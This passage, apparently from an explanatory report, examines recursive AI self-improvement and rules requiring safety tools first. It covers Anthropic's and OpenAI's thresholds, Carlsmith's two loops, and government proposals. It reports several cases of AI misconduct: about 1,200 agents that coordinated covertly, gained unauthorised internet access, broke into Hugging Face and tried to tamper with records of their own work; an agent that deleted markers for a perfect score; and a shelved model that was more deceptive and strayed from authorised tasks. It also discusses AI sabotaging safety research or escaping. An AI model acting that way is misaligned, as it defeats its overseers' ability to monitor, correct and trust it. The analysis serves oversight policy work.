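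Developers may also test models at the wrong time. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, developers following current safety frameworks test models with good scaffolds but schedule new assessments around training. If an agent rewrites its scaffold between two assessments, nobody examines the result. The memory experiments suggest this gap matters, because an agent's behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay the same.

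Checks on training data and on finished models have weaknesses too. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening. Newer models also more often show signs of recognising that they are being tested.

Monitoring could catch what tests miss, but only if its records are reliable. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents inside OpenAI that were supposed to work separately on security tests coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. These agents were not modifying themselves, but anyone overseeing a self-modifying system would rely on similar records. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and report that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

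### Did weak checking slow these systems down?

None of these systems waited for tools that could verify its goals. Researchers supplied the precautions, such as isolated computers, time limits and records of every change, and the systems made whatever edits the loop allowed. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI with goals of its own would hold back, as Salib predicts. They provide more evidence about the engineering claim that changes nobody can check properly will eventually break the system.

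Bad changes were common, and poor checks on performance limited progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained only three points on SWE-bench when it could not return to earlier agents. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect when they chose records for training their model. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 26.1 when they kept records that led to a better result, 30.7 when they kept records that showed sound working methods, and 53.3 when they required both. People who want faster self-improvement therefore have good reason to build better checks.

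But the checks that made these systems more capable mostly tested for failures that lower performance. Deleting the markers earned an agent a perfect score, and an agent that becomes more willing to write harmful code may be just as good at programming. A loop that selects for performance can continue despite such changes. The engineering argument is right that self-improvement needs checking, but people need much more checking to trust the result than the loop needs to continue.

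The constraint could be tighter at a large company. AIDE² could reject 92 of its 99 rewrites because each took few resources to try, whereas a company whose training runs take months can try very few new models. A fault that ruins one of those runs would cost the company a great deal, so it has a strong commercial reason to look for such faults, but less reason to look for a change in the model's goals that leaves its performance intact.

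## Safety first as a rule for companies and governments

AI can keep improving itself without the checks people need to trust the results, and today's models do not hold back in the way Salib predicts. For safety tools to come first, people will probably have to insist on it.

### The argument for the rule

The argument has three premises.

1. AI may at some point improve faster than its overseers can notice a problem, decide what to do and act.
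2. Good safety tools take a long time to build and test.
3. Once the loop has outrun its overseers, a new tool may come too late, because the harm has already happened or because the system can now interfere with the tool.

It follows that people should have the tools before the loop gets that fast.

This conclusion is weaker than "safety first" suggests. AI already does much of the work of improving AI, so it is too late to build the tools before self-improvement begins. Someone has to choose a later deadline without knowing how fast self-improvement will become. The argument also assumes that overseers cannot stop the process. If they could reliably halt it for as long as they liked, they could build the missing tools during the halt. The tools most needed in advance are therefore a reliable way to halt self-improvement and a way to tell when to use it.

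The general principle is older than modern AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that a ban on a useful technology is unlikely to hold everywhere forever, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many countries had the weapons.

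For self-improvement, Bostrom's principle favours faster work on interpretability, monitoring and containment, and slower work on automating AI research. It doesn't require the safety work to be finished before the automation work can continue. A company could therefore follow the principle by spending more on safety each year and still break the stricter rule that safety must come first.

### Carlsmith's two loops

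The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wants AI to do much of the safety work as its capabilities grow, a strategy he calls "AI for AI safety". He compares the *capability frontier*, which is how capable the best AI systems are, with the *safety range*, which is how capable they could be while people could still develop them safely.

The capability frontier and the safety range each have a feedback loop. AI labour pushes the frontier forward, which produces better AI labour. People also use AI inside the safety range to widen that range, which lets them safely use more capable AI to widen it again. To avoid losing control, people have to keep the frontier inside the safety range, either by widening the range fast enough or by holding the frontier back.

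AI already helps with some of this work by scoring outputs during training, labeling parts of neural networks for interpretability researchers, and searching transcripts for signs of deception. Carlsmith expects later systems to automate alignment research more fully, strengthen cybersecurity, and watch for AI systems that have escaped control. They could also help develop chips with built-in monitoring, which would make a slowdown easier to enforce.

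To illustrate what the safety loop has to achieve, suppose the safety range now extends three doublings of capability beyond the frontier. The table shows how long that margin would last.

| How AI affects research | Frontier, doublings a year | Safety range, doublings a year | Margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 3 | 2 | 3 years |
| Doubles the pace of capability research only | 6 | 2 | 9 months |
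| Doubles the pace of both | 6 | 4 | 18 months |
| Doubles capability research, triples safety research | 6 | 6 | indefinitely |

If safety research starts out slower than capabilities research, equal help from AI is not enough to preserve the safety margin. If AI doubles the speed of both, the margin disappears in half the time. Nobody can measure the safety range this precisely, but the same problem would arise on any scale where safety is falling behind.

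AI will probably help capability research more than safety research, because capability results are easier to check. Chan and colleagues find that the balance varies by field. In cybersecurity, AI might speed up both attack and defence. In biology, AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

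Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If people can slow AI development for only a limited time, he thinks the sweet spot would be a good time to do it, because they would have powerful AI to help them. He admits that the sweet spot may not exist, or that AI may pass through it too quickly for it to matter. A hard takeoff would make the second more likely.

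People who want the tools first object to this plan. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who call it an "ordering error" to rely on AI for alignment before AI is aligned. As of early 2024, MIRI's leaders went further and doubted that people could solve alignment at their present level of ability. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, which would probably require a long pause in AI development.

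Carlsmith takes the underlying worries seriously. People might fail to get good safety research out of an AI, or fail to recognise it. An AI might do honest work on capabilities but sabotage its work on safety, and an AI capable enough to help might also be capable enough to escape. These worries are strongest when people hand over research they cannot judge, and much weaker for tasks such as writing computer-checked proofs about software. Leahy and his colleagues are probably right to oppose delegating all alignment research to an AI nobody can trust, but that is no reason to refuse its help with work people can check.

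### What the rule would cost

Some of the tools may be impossible to build in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, acknowledges that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future systems will need. A method for reading goals in today's models may fail on a successor with a different design. Carlsmith also points out that holding back capabilities stalls the safety loop, because safety researchers then have only weaker AI to work with.

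This is a good reason not to demand a complete set of tools now. But secure records, isolated test networks and procedures for stopping a training run don't depend on knowing how the next model will think. A rule could require these immediately and leave tests of a model's goals for later.

Carlsmith acknowledges that a plan to race towards danger and slow down only at the last moment gives people reason to doubt that anyone will slow down. Earlier pauses might make later ones easier, because governments and companies would have practised coordinating and built some of the systems a pause requires.

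Delay also postpones benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Bostrom argued in 2002 for developing superintelligence early, despite its dangers, because it could reduce other risks. Chan and colleagues also warn that if powers to slow research are badly designed, a government could abuse them to hold back every company except the one it favours.

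The downside of a delay depends heavily on what would end it. A company can start keeping tamper-proof records in a reasonable time, but it might never be able to prove that a model has the right goals, since nobody can yet state the theorem that such a proof would have to establish.

The most influential objection so far is that one developer's restraint does not bind the others. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company then gave up its pledge to pause, and that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models.

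That could well happen. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop first. The argument also doesn't justify skipping precautions that barely slow a company down. It works best as a case for rules that bind all the leading developers at once.

### Anthropic's threshold

The policy that replaced Anthropic's pledge still has a threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects "dramatic acceleration", meaning AI progress at twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research. To count as dramatic acceleration, automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

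Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms normally contribute a threefold gain each per year, which makes a combined ninefold gain. At twice the pace, the yearly gain would be 81-fold. After readers found an earlier version ambiguous, Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity.

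The July 2026 revision also excludes the case where AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose ideas became so hard to find that progress would have halved without AI, but AI research kept it at the old pace. AI would have doubled progress relative to what people could do alone, but Anthropic would not count this as dramatic acceleration. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of an explosion, but it means the company could come to depend heavily on AI research, and lose much of its ability to check that research, without crossing the threshold.

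On November 2, 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it, because METR had found that progress had roughly doubled. On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it amended its filing again to say that it had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

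METR had already judged it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic admits in the November 2 filing that it has previously failed to spot large increases in its research speed promptly, and may do so again, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This seriously weakens any rule that takes effect only when a company notices a change. If research doubles in speed and the company takes three months to realise it, it will have made what used to be six months of progress before the rule applies.

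Anthropic does not have to stop if it crosses the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company instead commits to pursuing the relevant goals on its safety roadmap, including ambitious security projects, central records of all critical AI development work, and alignment tests that use interpretability. AI would search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. These measures are useful, but Anthropic describes its roadmap as public goals, "not hard commitments", and self-improvement can go ahead before the goals are met.

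Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and should allow for the possibility that AI has tampered with the evidence. The tools needed to make such an argument would have to come first.

Anthropic promises to delay its work to meet that standard only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If all competitors with comparable models can already make strong safety arguments, it promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one of those competitors can't make a strong safety argument. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its leaders.

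Outside reviewers have some influence, since the policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. But the November announcement was based on expected models, so this requirement may not apply until Anthropic decides that a particular model has crossed the threshold.

Such reviews can find faults. When METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate to show this. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Nine months later, Anthropic announced that AI had sped up research enough to meet the company's threshold.

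Anthropic may adopt something closer to a tools-first rule. In the November 2 filing, it said it did not intend to let Claude design new frontier models with full autonomy, even if this became technically possible, unless people could oversee and understand the process. IT之家 reports that the company is considering changing its policy to keep people in charge of development. How much that would achieve depends on what "in charge" means, because a weak version of the rule would let a person approve changes without understanding them.

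### OpenAI's thresholds and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's counterpart to this policy is its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 edition has two thresholds for self-improvement, "High" and "Critical", and the second is the one to compare with Anthropic's. A model reaches "High" when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security, but it can continue the research.

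| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that counts | Replacing all research scientists and engineers | A superhuman AI research scientist |
| Speed that counts | Twice the earlier pace | Five times the 2024 pace, kept up for several months |
| What follows | Safety goals, risk reports and sometimes external review | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
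| If rivals are less careful | Generally no duty to delay | OpenAI may relax its requirements after saying so publicly |

Anthropic's threshold is met earlier and requires less of the company. OpenAI's rule is closer to requiring tools first, but its speed test is met only after several months of fivefold progress, by which time a company will have made well over a year of progress at the 2024 pace. The test for a superhuman researcher might give earlier warning, if the company recognised such a system. OpenAI has since tightened its safety requirements, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that they were slowing its releases.

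Safety tests led OpenAI to drop its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

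This is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a product when its tests go badly, even under heavy competition, but weaker evidence that a company would stop self-improvement. A company that holds back a release can still use the model to write code or produce training data unless it also restricts internal use. The decision also depended on the tests finding faults, and a model that hid its faults might have passed. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

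### What governments could require

Chan and colleagues first suggest mandatory reporting, because companies hold most of the evidence governments need. Companies would report how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how people oversee internal AI systems, and what goes wrong. They would also report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. The share spent on running AI researchers would help settle whether the current self-improvement loop is close to sustaining itself.

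Confidential reports to a government would also avoid the redactions that weakened METR's public assessment of Anthropic. A regulator could read the details without publishing them, though it would need good security and staff who understood them.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators test systems before companies use them internally, or that auditors work inside the companies. They point to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and the supervisors of national banks as models. In a voluntary version of this, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October 2026, according to its post *An update on independent evaluators*. Auditors can warn of a problem, but they can stop a company only if the law or the company gives them that power.

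Some of their other ideas go beyond giving notice. Governments could allow development to continue only if adequate safety measures were in place, such as robust monitoring of automated research, which would be a tools-first rule. They could also require companies to run some systems only on isolated networks, which would have to be set up beforehand. Officials and data centre operators could prepare ways to pause particular research workloads, an ability on which the rest of the argument depends.

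A limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period does not require any particular oversight tool, but it gives overseers time to build and use such tools. Chan and colleagues offer all these measures for policymakers to consider and do not say exactly where the limits should lie. They also want research into how to verify that companies and countries comply, since otherwise each would suspect the others of cheating.

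Ord makes a more modest suggestion, that governments require companies to report their generation times. This would only give governments notice, but it would cost little, and overseers could use the reports to judge whether they could still finish an audit before the next system arrived. Governments would also need to know how much each generation improves on the last, because that can increase while the generation time stays the same.

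Anthropic's leaders say they want the industry to slow down. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that in June the company called on AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Brinsa reports that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that it will not slow down alone. He also finds that its core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

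Pacing AI development requires deciding what to measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 2026 paper for Anthropic, Kaplan reports that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses that number to define a frontier model. A limit on the size of training runs could therefore miss much of the progress it was meant to slow. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit on all the computing power a company uses for research might work better.

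Developers can detect self-improvement by measuring capabilities, even before any safety tool exists. If they agreed to limit their rate of progress, the measurements would show whether they had kept to the limit. They would also need to measure models in internal use, because a company could otherwise keep its public releases within the limit while its private models improved faster.

The most restrictive proposal is a legal ban. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and certain precursors to it, and would pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Casar now considers a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

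A ban goes further than requiring tools first, because it forbids self-improvement whether or not the tools exist. It would become a tools-first rule only if the law let companies resume once they met a safety standard. Its effect would depend on how the law defined recursive self-improvement. If the definition covered any AI that helps build better AI, the law would prohibit the coding agents that every leading developer now uses. A definition limited to AI that builds its successor with no human involvement would allow current practice, and a company could comply by having one person approve each new model. Inspectors could enforce a definition between these two only if they knew how much of the work people still did, which Chan and colleagues want companies to report.
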